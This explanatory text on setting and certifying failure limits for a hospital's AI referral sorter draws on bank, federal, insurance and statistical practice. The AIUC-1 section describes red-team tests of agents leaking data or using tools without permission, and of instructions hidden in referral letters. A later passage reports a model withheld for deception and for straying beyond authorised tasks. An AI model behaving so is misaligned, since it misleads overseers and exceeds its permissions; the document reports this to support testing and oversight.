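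Regulators do set the tolerance for one kind of bank model. A value-at-risk model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under a test that the Basel Committee, the international forum of bank supervisors, introduced in 1996, the bank counts how often its actual loss exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three such exceptions. The number determines what follows:

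| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | None |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Higher capital requirement |
| 10 or more | Red | Largest increase, and the bank may lose permission to use the model |

This test has a failure limit, a sample size and a fixed response, and its designers calculated how often luck would affect the result. An accurate model lands outside the green zone about 11% of the time. But the test is lenient toward bad models. A model that fails on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

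The Basel test presumes that a bank's model is accurate until the evidence shows otherwise. A safety certificate should presume that a system is unsafe until the evidence shows that it meets the limit. With 250 days of data and a 1% limit, no bank could pass such a certification test at 95% confidence, because even a year with no exceptions would leave an upper bound of about 1.2% on the exception rate. Basel's leniency is reasonable because a bad result usually leads to a higher capital requirement and supervisors repeat the count continually. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a system needs the stricter presumption.

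### High-impact AI in federal agencies

American federal agencies also approve their own AI, but they have less freedom to skip the procedure. In April 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), sent them a binding memorandum, M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI and was still in force in August 2026.

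AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and patient diagnosis is among them. A referral sorter in a veterans' hospital would probably count if the hospital relied on its decisions. For such a system, the agency must:

- test it before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
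- complete an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system and a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor its performance and any harm it does;
- train the staff who operate it;
- arrange human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal;
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

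The testing rule sensibly requires an agency that can't see a supplier's code, model or data to test the system another way. The agency can query the system and observe the answers, or give the supplier test cases and obtain the results. Querying gives better evidence because the supplier can't prepare for the particular cases.

The practices include no failure rate. The assessment must support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an agency could meet this requirement without measuring anything. The agency must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level". The agency itself decides what level is "appropriate", as organisations do under the EU AI Act.

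The duty to stop is much clearer when an agency hasn't carried out the practices. It must then safely discontinue the system, however well the system works, unless one of two exceptions applies. A pilot of limited size and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and staff apply the practices where they can. The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system after determining in writing that following them would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

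### What happened at the deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had also retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update.

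Agencies rarely used waivers. The one that FedScoop describes excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the Department of Energy had not classified that tool as high-impact. Reclassifying a system was an easier way to avoid the requirements. The same department moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at another laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Some of these changes may have been right, since a records system doesn't obviously threaten anyone's safety. But reclassification removes every duty at once, whereas a waiver covers only the practices it names, and the chief AI officer has to recertify it every year.

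*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register compiled from the agencies' own reports, lists 3,611 systems, 445 of them high-impact. For each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had reported nothing. Outsiders have no evidence of a safeguard when its field is blank, though the safeguard may still exist.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI which evaluates job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It reasoned that the AI is usually not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool which assesses and recommends candidates can greatly influence who gets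 hired without being subject to the safeguards.

The personnel office's argument holds if the review is independent, but independent review takes a lot of work. The hospital's system marks about 180,000 referrals a year as routine, or 720 per working day. At two minutes each, rereading them all would occupy three nurses full-time. A hospital that bought the system to save labour would be tempted to have one nurse skim them, and the software would then in practice be making the decision. Vought's memorandum covers this case, because under it a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

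### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

An outside auditor can be more detached than a colleague. To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor examines its management system. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. An annex to the standard lists 38 reference controls, including one on how the organisation verifies and validates its AI systems. The organisation decides which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

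An auditor can therefore find that a hospital has no criteria for accepting a new system, which is useful, but does not decide whether any existing criteria are strict enough. Like EN 18286, the standard produces process evidence.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A certificate lasts a year but stays valid only if testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months. The testers try, for example, to make an agent reveal confidential data, produce harmful or invented answers, or use tools without permission.

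Quarterly testing has an advantage over a management-system audit because it can detect a new version that behaves worse. But the standard's 2025 text requires safeguards and tests without setting a maximum failure rate for all agents. The company revises the standard every quarter, so it could add one.

Even a published rate would be hard for the hospital to use. If testers hide instructions in 500 referral letters and fool the sorter with 10 of them, the failure rate is 2% for hostile letters, which hardly any general practitioner sends. The rate is useful for security, but the hospital can't multiply it by 200,000 referrals to predict how many patients it will miss. Insurers may eventually produce better figures, because those that pay for failures have a strong reason to count them in ordinary use.

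### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if the tool has had an independent bias audit in the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and the employer must publish the ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often.

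Suppose that a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a selection method may discriminate. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to it. The law also doesn't require a margin of error, so an employer could report the same 0.75 after selecting 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, even though samples that small provide almost no evidence.

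The impact ratio doesn't measure mistakes, so a tool that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1 for every group. Ignoring mistakes could be dangerous in medicine. Suppose the hospital's sorter marked 10% of referrals from each of two groups as urgent, for a perfect ratio of 1, but 15% of the second group's referrals really were urgent. The sorter would miss at least a third of that group's urgent patients.

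Compliance seems to be poor, though nobody can tell exactly how poor. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and the required notices to candidates for 13. The law only covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply, and the researchers could not tell which from outside. The term "principal basis" creates the same difficulty for federal agencies.

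The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Developers' release tests and the Illinois audits

Many hospital systems will be built on a general model from a large developer, which runs its own tests before release and may withhold a model that falls short. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in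 November.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal approval process can stop a product, which a written policy alone can't show. A model that passes such tests may still be bad at recognising an urgent referral.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first such requirement in any American state. An outside auditor should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own safety procedures, but the law applies to companies that build the most advanced models, not to a hospital that uses one to sort letters.

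### Which document contains the failure rate?

If the hospital collected all these documents for its referral sorter, it would find the following.

| Document | What it would contain | The sorter's failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation report on a bank's pattern | Comparison of the sorter's decisions with the correct ones | Yes, if clinicians reread enough routine referrals |
| Federal test and impact assessment | Results on metrics the agency chose | Only if the agency chose to measure it |
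| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Confirmation that the holder has an AI management system | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Confirmation that an agent has safeguards and has undergone tests | No |
| Bias audit on New York's pattern | Share of each group marked urgent | No |
| Developer's release test or Illinois audit | Findings about the underlying model or its developer | No |

The figure is thus most likely to appear in a document the hospital writes itself. The hospital could have clinicians who were not involved in buying the system reread 20,000 randomly chosen referrals without seeing how the sorter had marked them. If they found 9 urgent cases that the sorter had marked routine, the observed failure rate would be 0.45 per 1,000, and the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 0.79. Both are below the hospital's limit of 1 per 1,000. No bank regulator or federal memorandum would have required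 the hospital to calculate the bound or choose that limit.

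## How would an error budget for one deployment be set?

No regulator sets the hospital's limit of one failure per 1,000 referrals, so the hospital has to choose a limit and be able to defend it. It also has to decide how much risk of certifying a bad system it will accept. People call both numbers an error budget, which can cause expensive misunderstandings. A supplier that offers "an error budget of 5%" might mean that its sorter may fail on 10,000 of the year's 200,000 referrals, or that a sorter whose failure rate is at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test.

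### Failures and false certificates

Error budgets come from software reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. A product manager sets a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to a Google game service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may therefore fail on 1,000 of them. If it fails on more, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. The rule settles a standing dispute between developers, who want to release features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Without it, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the outcome might depend on who negotiates better.

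The hospital can use Google's arithmetic, but it needs a different response when the budget runs out. Google stops releases because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. A freeze would not help if the sorter began to fail more often because the case mix had changed, so the hospital needs a rule for restricting or withdrawing the sorter. The hospital also shouldn't treat the budget as something to use up. Google wants a service to be only slightly more reliable than its target, because extra reliability delays new features, and a team that has trouble launching may loosen the target. If the hospital's budget allows 200 missed patients and it misses only 100, the unused half is not a waste.

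Thurgood's policy requires an investigation of any incident that uses more than a fifth of the four-week budget, and this rule would suit the hospital well. The hospital's budget for four weeks is about 15 failures, so it would investigate any single fault that caused four or more.

The certification error, α, is the budget for false certificates. It describes the test, so it stays at 5% whether the sorter later misses 50 patients or 500. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the acceptable risk from how bad each kind of mistake is. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a regulator should allow deployment only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

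An α of 5% doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the hospital tests 100 good sorters and 100 whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, and 80 of the good ones pass. About five of the bad ones pass too, so the odds that a certified sorter is bad are 5 to 80, or 1 to 16. To get to 1 to 100, the hospital would need an α of 0.8%, and a larger test so that 80 good sorters still pass. (This is a pessimistic case, because sorters far above the limit pass much less often.)

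### Four ways to choose the limit

An organisation that never states a limit still sets one implicitly through the precautions it chooses, a point that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes about AI developers. If the hospital pays one nurse to check doubtful letters but not two, it has accepted the failures that the second nurse would have caught. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks.

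The most intuitive limit is the failure rate of the people the system replaces. Safety engineers sometimes call this GAMAB, short for the French for "generally at least as good as", and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists it among the widely used criteria. Both the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles use human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to an AI reviewer that helps people evaluate tenders. The inconsistency rate was 2.8%, below a preset limit of 5% with 95% confidence, and the case study concludes that the AI adds no risk beyond the usual variation between human reviewers. But reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so a low inconsistency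 rate is weaker evidence than equal accuracy would be.

Suppose the hospital's nurses miss 1.2 urgent cases per 1,000 referrals, or 240 a year. Parity would then set the limit at 1.2 per 1,000, but an equal total can hide a shift of harm from one group of patients to another. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that a credible target for self-driving cars has to consider whether they put vulnerable road users at greater risk, as well as the overall death rate. Similarly, the sorter could miss 240 patients a year, and 150 of them could be people whose letters had been machine-translated.

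Another method weighs the expected harm against the benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide whether a program should inspect X-ray images of welds. The paper compares an inspector, the program alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images where the program detects a serious defect. It assumes that the inspector makes no mistakes and costs £350 per image. The hybrid is the cheapest option when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound if every defect is a crack, or more than 82.4% if every defect is porosity (small gas pockets). The program's error rates are the same in both cases, so no single error rate could serve as the limit for every site.

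Suppose the sorter saves the hospital £1 of nurses' time per referral, and a missed urgent patient costs £10,000 in harm. The saving offsets 0.1 extra failures per 1,000 referrals, which raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.3. The hospital would then accept 20 more missed patients a year to save £200,000. Many people would reject this trade simply because the hospital keeps the money while the patients bear the harm. The result also depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to a missed patient, which nobody can observe. The calculation is easier to justify for Google's advertising business, because a failed request costs Google itself a known amount of revenue.

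British safety law instead requires an organisation to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the organisation must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a failure is valued at £10,000 and a second check costs the hospital £15,000 for each failure it prevents, an ordinary analysis would reject the check, but ALARP might still require it. If the check cost £1 million per failure prevented, the hospital could probably refuse.

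ALARP gives the hospital a reason to keep improving a sorter that is already within its limit, but it doesn't produce a number that a test could check. HSE acknowledges that "there is no simple formula", and a new technology may have no established good practice to compare with. The organisation that wants to use the system is also the first to judge whether the risk is low enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that a risk owner who considers further precautions grossly disproportionate might deploy regardless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that many industries therefore set a hard ceiling and apply ALARP only below it.

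The ceiling could be a publicly fixed figure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes at most 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests for medical triage, credit decisions and legal filings, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. These limits are easy to check and hard to manipulate, but they are crude, since the same limit of 1 applies to a referral that a nurse will reread and to a legal filing that will go unreviewed. Bajaj bases that figure partly on the EU AI Act, which contains no failure rate, so it is best read as one researcher's suggestion.

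*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sets the threshold for robustness tests at the higher of two pass rates: a fixed floor for the field, and the provider's documented rate minus a tolerated drop. If the floor is 99.9%, the documented rate 99.95% and the tolerated drop 0.02 percentage points, the system must reach 99.93%. This holds providers to their claims, but a provider can lower its threshold as far as the floor by claiming a lower rate. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the inputs still rest on expert judgement.

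The hospital would do best to combine the methods too. It could set its limit at 1 per 1,000, the stricter of the nurses' rate (1.2) and Bajaj's ceiling (1), and then adopt any further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, a competent authority, rather than the hospital or its supplier, publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the input domain, meaning the range of variation within which the system must behave reliably. For the sorter, the domain might include spelling mistakes and blurred scans but not letters in French. In the second stage, a tester checks whether the upper bound on the failure rate is within the authority's limit. Levy and Perl recommend an estimator called RoMA for this check.

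The separation is useful because engineers can measure how often a sorter fails, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many missed patients are acceptable. If the authority states that limit beforehand, patients can contest it, and anyone who repeats the test can confirm or overturn the certificate. Levy and Perl compare the limit to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some drivers who obey it will still crash.

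They don't explain how an authority should choose the number, beyond requiring a public and defensible process. They also warn that for tasks such as acute clinical triage there may be no accident record to derive a limit from. The hospital is better placed because it can measure how often its nurses miss urgent referrals. For now it would have to set the limit itself, and since it also wants the savings, it should at least publish the limit and its reasons before the test.

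### The hospital's budget by type of failure

Levy and Perl also propose a way to divide a limit among different causes of failure. For each condition, the tester multiplies how often the system meets it by how often the system fails under it. The sum must not exceed the limit:

(share of cases × failure rate), added over all conditions ≤ limit.

Their example is a car's emergency braking camera, which has to cope with glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, but they give no figures for these three conditions. They state the limit per hour of driving, while their test measures a probability per image, so somebody would have to convert one into the other before comparing the sum with the limit. The hospital avoids this problem by counting everything per referral.

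The sum treats all failures as equally bad. Bajaj instead counts a critical failure as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5, and the hospital adds these weights in the table. A mistake caused by a missing page does less harm because the family doctor's office usually notices and calls. When the sorter misjudges a complete letter, the patient often has a serious illness with unusual symptoms, and nobody has a reason to look again.

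| Type of failure | Share of referrals | Failures per 1,000 such referrals | Failures a year | Severity weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a handwritten letter | 10% | 4 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Misjudges a typed letter with a page missing | 10% | 1.6 | 32 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Misjudges a complete typed letter | 80% | 0.25 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Total | 100% | | 152 | | 176 |

Per 1,000 referrals, the unweighted sum is

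0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.76,

and the weighted sum is 0.88. Both are below 1, so the sorter is within a budget of 200 either way. The weighted result is fragile, however. If clinicians rated the failures on complete letters as critical, with a weight of 3, the total would be 216 and the sorter would be over budget without missing a single extra patient. The hospital therefore has to fix the weights before it sees the results, just as it fixes the limit. It should also ask whether the scale is steep enough. Bajaj's weights make six low-severity failures as bad as one critical failure, which is hard to accept if the first means a day's delay and the second a death.

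The hospital can turn the sum into separate allowances, for example 90 failures on handwritten letters, 40 on incomplete ones and 45 on complete ones. Their weighted total is 90 + 20 + 90 = 200. If a new version then misread 100 handwritten letters a year, it would exceed that allowance even if the weighted total stayed under 200, and the engineers would know to examine how it reads handwriting.

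### The conformance claim

A limit is only part of what the hospital has to write down. The statistical certificate that deVadoss proposes, called a "conformance claim", has eight fields, which the hospital could fill in like this:

| Field | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Frozen configuration: the exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits | Version 3.2 of the sorter, with its current instructions and access to earlier test results, identified by a digital fingerprint |
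| Declared case mix | 10% handwritten, 10% typed with a page missing, 80% typed and complete |
| Failure limit (τ) | 1 per 1,000 referrals |
| Certification error (α) | 5% |
| Monitoring error (β): the highest allowed chance of a false alarm while the system still meets its limit | 5% |
| Horizon: how many cases the claim covers | 200,000 referrals, about a year |
| Fallback | Nurses sort every referral |
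| Permitted policies: the rules that may decide when the system acts | The sorter may sort a letter or pass it to a nurse, but may not reject one |

The claim ends and the nurses take over if the monitoring raises an alarm, if anyone changes the configuration, or after 200,000 referrals. deVadoss leaves out severity weights for simplicity, so a hospital that used them would need to add them to the claim. Someone independent of the deployer also needs to check the case mix, because the deployer has an interest in declaring an easy one.

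An expiry date could matter in court because, in American law, someone who breaks a safety rule can be negligent for that reason alone. If regulation required such a claim, deVadoss argues, a hospital that kept its sorter running past the expiry date or after an alarm would have broken a duty stated in its own filing. A court would not have to decide what a reasonable hospital would have done.

### What the fallback costs

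Whether withdrawing a failing system is safer depends on what replaces it. Suppose the sorter's failure rate rises to 1.1 per 1,000, which is over its limit and would mean 220 missed patients a year. The nurses miss 1.2 per 1,000, so if they took over, the hospital would miss 240 and pay £200,000 more for their time. The hospital would do better to keep the sorter running while looking for the fault.

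deVadoss gives the general rule. Call the system's failure rate after it gets worse p₁, the fallback's failure rate p_f, and the fallback's extra cost per case f, measured as a fraction of the harm from one failure. Withdrawal reduces the total loss only if

f < p₁ − p_f.

If the sorter's rate rose to 3 per 1,000, withdrawal would prevent 1.8 failures per 1,000 referrals, worth £18,000 at £10,000 each. The nurses would cost an extra £1,000, so the hospital should clearly withdraw the sorter. But if it had let its experienced nurses go and had to hire agency staff at an extra £20 per referral, withdrawal would cost £20,000, slightly more than its benefit. An ALARP test would still favour withdrawal, because £20,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £18,000.

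A fallback can also harm other people. If the nurses come from a ward, the patients there get less attention. Another HSE page, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, asks organisations to count any risk that a safety measure transfers to others against the measure's benefits.

deVadoss illustrates the rule with 2,000 simulated streams of 2,000 cases each. Halfway through each stream, the system's failure rate jumps from 2% to 20%. A monitor notices after 55 cases on average and switches to a fallback that fails 1% of the time. The table shows the average total loss per stream, with each failure counted as 1.

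| Fallback's extra cost per case | Loss if the system keeps running | Loss if the monitor withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219.9 | 40.6 |
| 0.15 | 219.9 | 182.2 |
| 0.20 | 219.9 | 229.4 |
| 0.30 | 219.9 | 323.9 |

Withdrawal stops being worthwhile when the loss it causes reaches 0.19, which matches the formula (0.20 − 0.01). If the failure rate rises only to 8%, the threshold is about 0.07. The simulation shows how misleading a count of failures can be, because withdrawal cuts failures from 219.9 to 40.6 in every row, including the two where it increases the total loss. It doesn't test the rule against reality, since the result follows from the algebra.

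deVadoss therefore wants incident reports to include how many cases the fallback handled and what that cost. The hospital would also need the nurses' failure rate, which it can measure by having clinicians recheck a random sample of the nurses' decisions in the same way as the sorter's.

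## How many tests show that a failure limit is met?

The hospital has to show that its sorter marks no more than one urgent case per 1,000 referrals as routine. If clinicians reread a random sample and find no failures, the sample must contain at least 2,995 referrals for the hospital to be 95% confident that the limit is met. If they find some failures, it must contain more. A limit of 1% takes far fewer referrals to test, while a limit of one in a billion takes so many that testing it is almost impossible.

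### A test with no failures

Take a sorter whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. It gets through one referral without failing with probability 0.999, and through n referrals in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The hospital allows a certification error of 5%, so it needs an n that makes this probability 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so n = 2,995.

The same reasoning gives the upper confidence bound after n trials without a failure:

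1 − α^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials give a bound of about 0.1%. For an AI system that sorts patient referrals, this rule requires that the test sample represent the referrals the system will meet and that the clinicians recognise every failure.

At two minutes per letter, one clinician could reread 2,995 referrals in about 100 hours, which is feasible. But with this test, the hospital would often reject good systems. A sorter that fails on average once in 2,000 referrals, half as often as the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of passing, because it must get through all 2,995 without a failure (0.9995^2,995).

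### Allowing for bad luck

A fairer test has more referrals and allows a few failures. After k failures in n trials, the upper confidence bound is the failure rate U at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only α:

(n choose i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i), added over i = 0 to k, = α.

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound, and deVadoss uses it for certification. With k = 0, it reduces to the zero-failure rule. Every test in the table has a certification error of 5% at the hospital's limit.

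| Failures allowed | Referrals needed | Chance of passing for a sorter that fails once in 2,000 | Chance of passing for a sorter that fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |

The last test uses about a tenth of the year's referrals and would take one clinician roughly 16 weeks of full-time reading. How much testing the hospital needs depends on how often the sorter fails. If it fails once in 10,000 referrals, a test of 4,742 referrals gives it a 92% chance of passing. If it fails 0.76 times per 1,000 referrals, as in the earlier budget, it has only about a 29% chance of passing even the largest test in the table. Clinicians would have to reread about 100,000 referrals to give that sorter an 80% chance, and improving it would probably be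 cheaper.

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to test 2,995 referrals, finds one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 in the hope of finding no more. This gives a sorter whose failure rate is exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### From one in 100 to one in a billion

Each tenfold reduction in the limit multiplies the number of trials by ten. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number by only about 50%. The last column shows how long the hospital would take to receive enough referrals for a test with no failures to show, at 95% confidence, that the limit is met.

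| Failure limit | Clean trials at 95% | Clean trials at 99% | Time to receive them (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | Half a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 15 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 15,000 years |

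Two papers from 1993 explain why the amount of testing in the bottom rows is impractical for most safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy of the system would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

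Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.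 A tester would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which again takes an impossibly long test.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion by another method. If a program has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is about 50%. An assessor would therefore have to observe a billion hours of failure-free operation to give the program about a 50% chance of running correctly for another billion.

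A development method's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next will also be reliable enough. This is a problem for aviation, which relies on process evidence, because a 92% chance of meeting a limit of one in a billion is far from an assurance of meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by forbidding anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, a figure that about 30,000 failure-free trials could support.

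Ordinary limits are still worth measuring. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their extreme target takes only about 1.3 years. A referral sorter is also easy to run faster than real time, but clinicians can't check its answers any faster. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in some useful cases but not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. An organisation that only follows the standards may then miss a chance to reduce risk. The hospital could easily make that mistake, because its limit is well within the testable range.

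### What prior beliefs add

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with other evidence. The assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate is, which statisticians call a prior, and then updates it with the results. Suppose that the assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After k clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

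(k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1).

After 4,602 clean trials, for example, the next 46 will be clean with a probability of 99%.

The Bayesian calculation gives the probability that a system which has passed will keep working, which is more useful to know than the classical test's limit on how often bad systems pass. But this probability depends on the prior, and few assessors could defend the belief that a failure rate of 90% is exactly as likely as one of 10%.

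Instead of a full prior, conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few probabilities from the assessor, such as the chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The method then finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) keeps three probabilities from the prior that treats all rates as equally likely and discards the rest. Reaching 99% for the next 46 trials then takes between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials, compared with 4,602 under the full prior. If the system fails once during the test, it takes between 52,000 and 63,000 trials, compared with 9,229.

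Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 trials thus came from details of the prior that nobody had justified. An assessor with good independent evidence can start from stronger beliefs and need fewer tests. For conventional software, that evidence may even support some probability that the program has no faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that such a claim is realistic for machine learning, because failures are too easy to find. Prior beliefs therefore probably won't reduce the hospital's rereading by much.

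*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. The hospital can reduce the correlation by drawing its 2,995 referrals at random from the whole year instead of taking them in a row from the same few clinics.

### RoMA and gRoMA

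Levy and Perl recommend an estimator called RoMA. RoMA and its extension, gRoMA, need fewer tests because they estimate how often rare failures occur from near misses. Levy helped develop both.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often a small random disturbance, such as a scratch on a camera lens, makes a neural network misclassify a picture. It creates many slightly disturbed copies of one picture and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again. If either check succeeds, it uses the curve to calculate how often the network's confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen level. If both fail, it gives no result.

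In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and the threshold was 0.6. According to the curve, about 4% of disturbed copies would score above the threshold. The curve's advantage over counting failures is greatest when failures are so rare that the sample contains none, because the curve still gives an estimate.

That figure is reliable only if the curve continues beyond the data. Only 1,282 of 10,000 test pictures produced normally distributed scores before rescaling. Rescaling often fixes the shape, but no check can confirm the shape where there are no observations. Suppose one kind of smudge makes the network confidently wrong in one copy out of 100,000. A sample of 10,000 copies will miss it about 90% of the time. The remaining scores may fit the curve very well, and RoMA could then report a failure rate of one in a billion.

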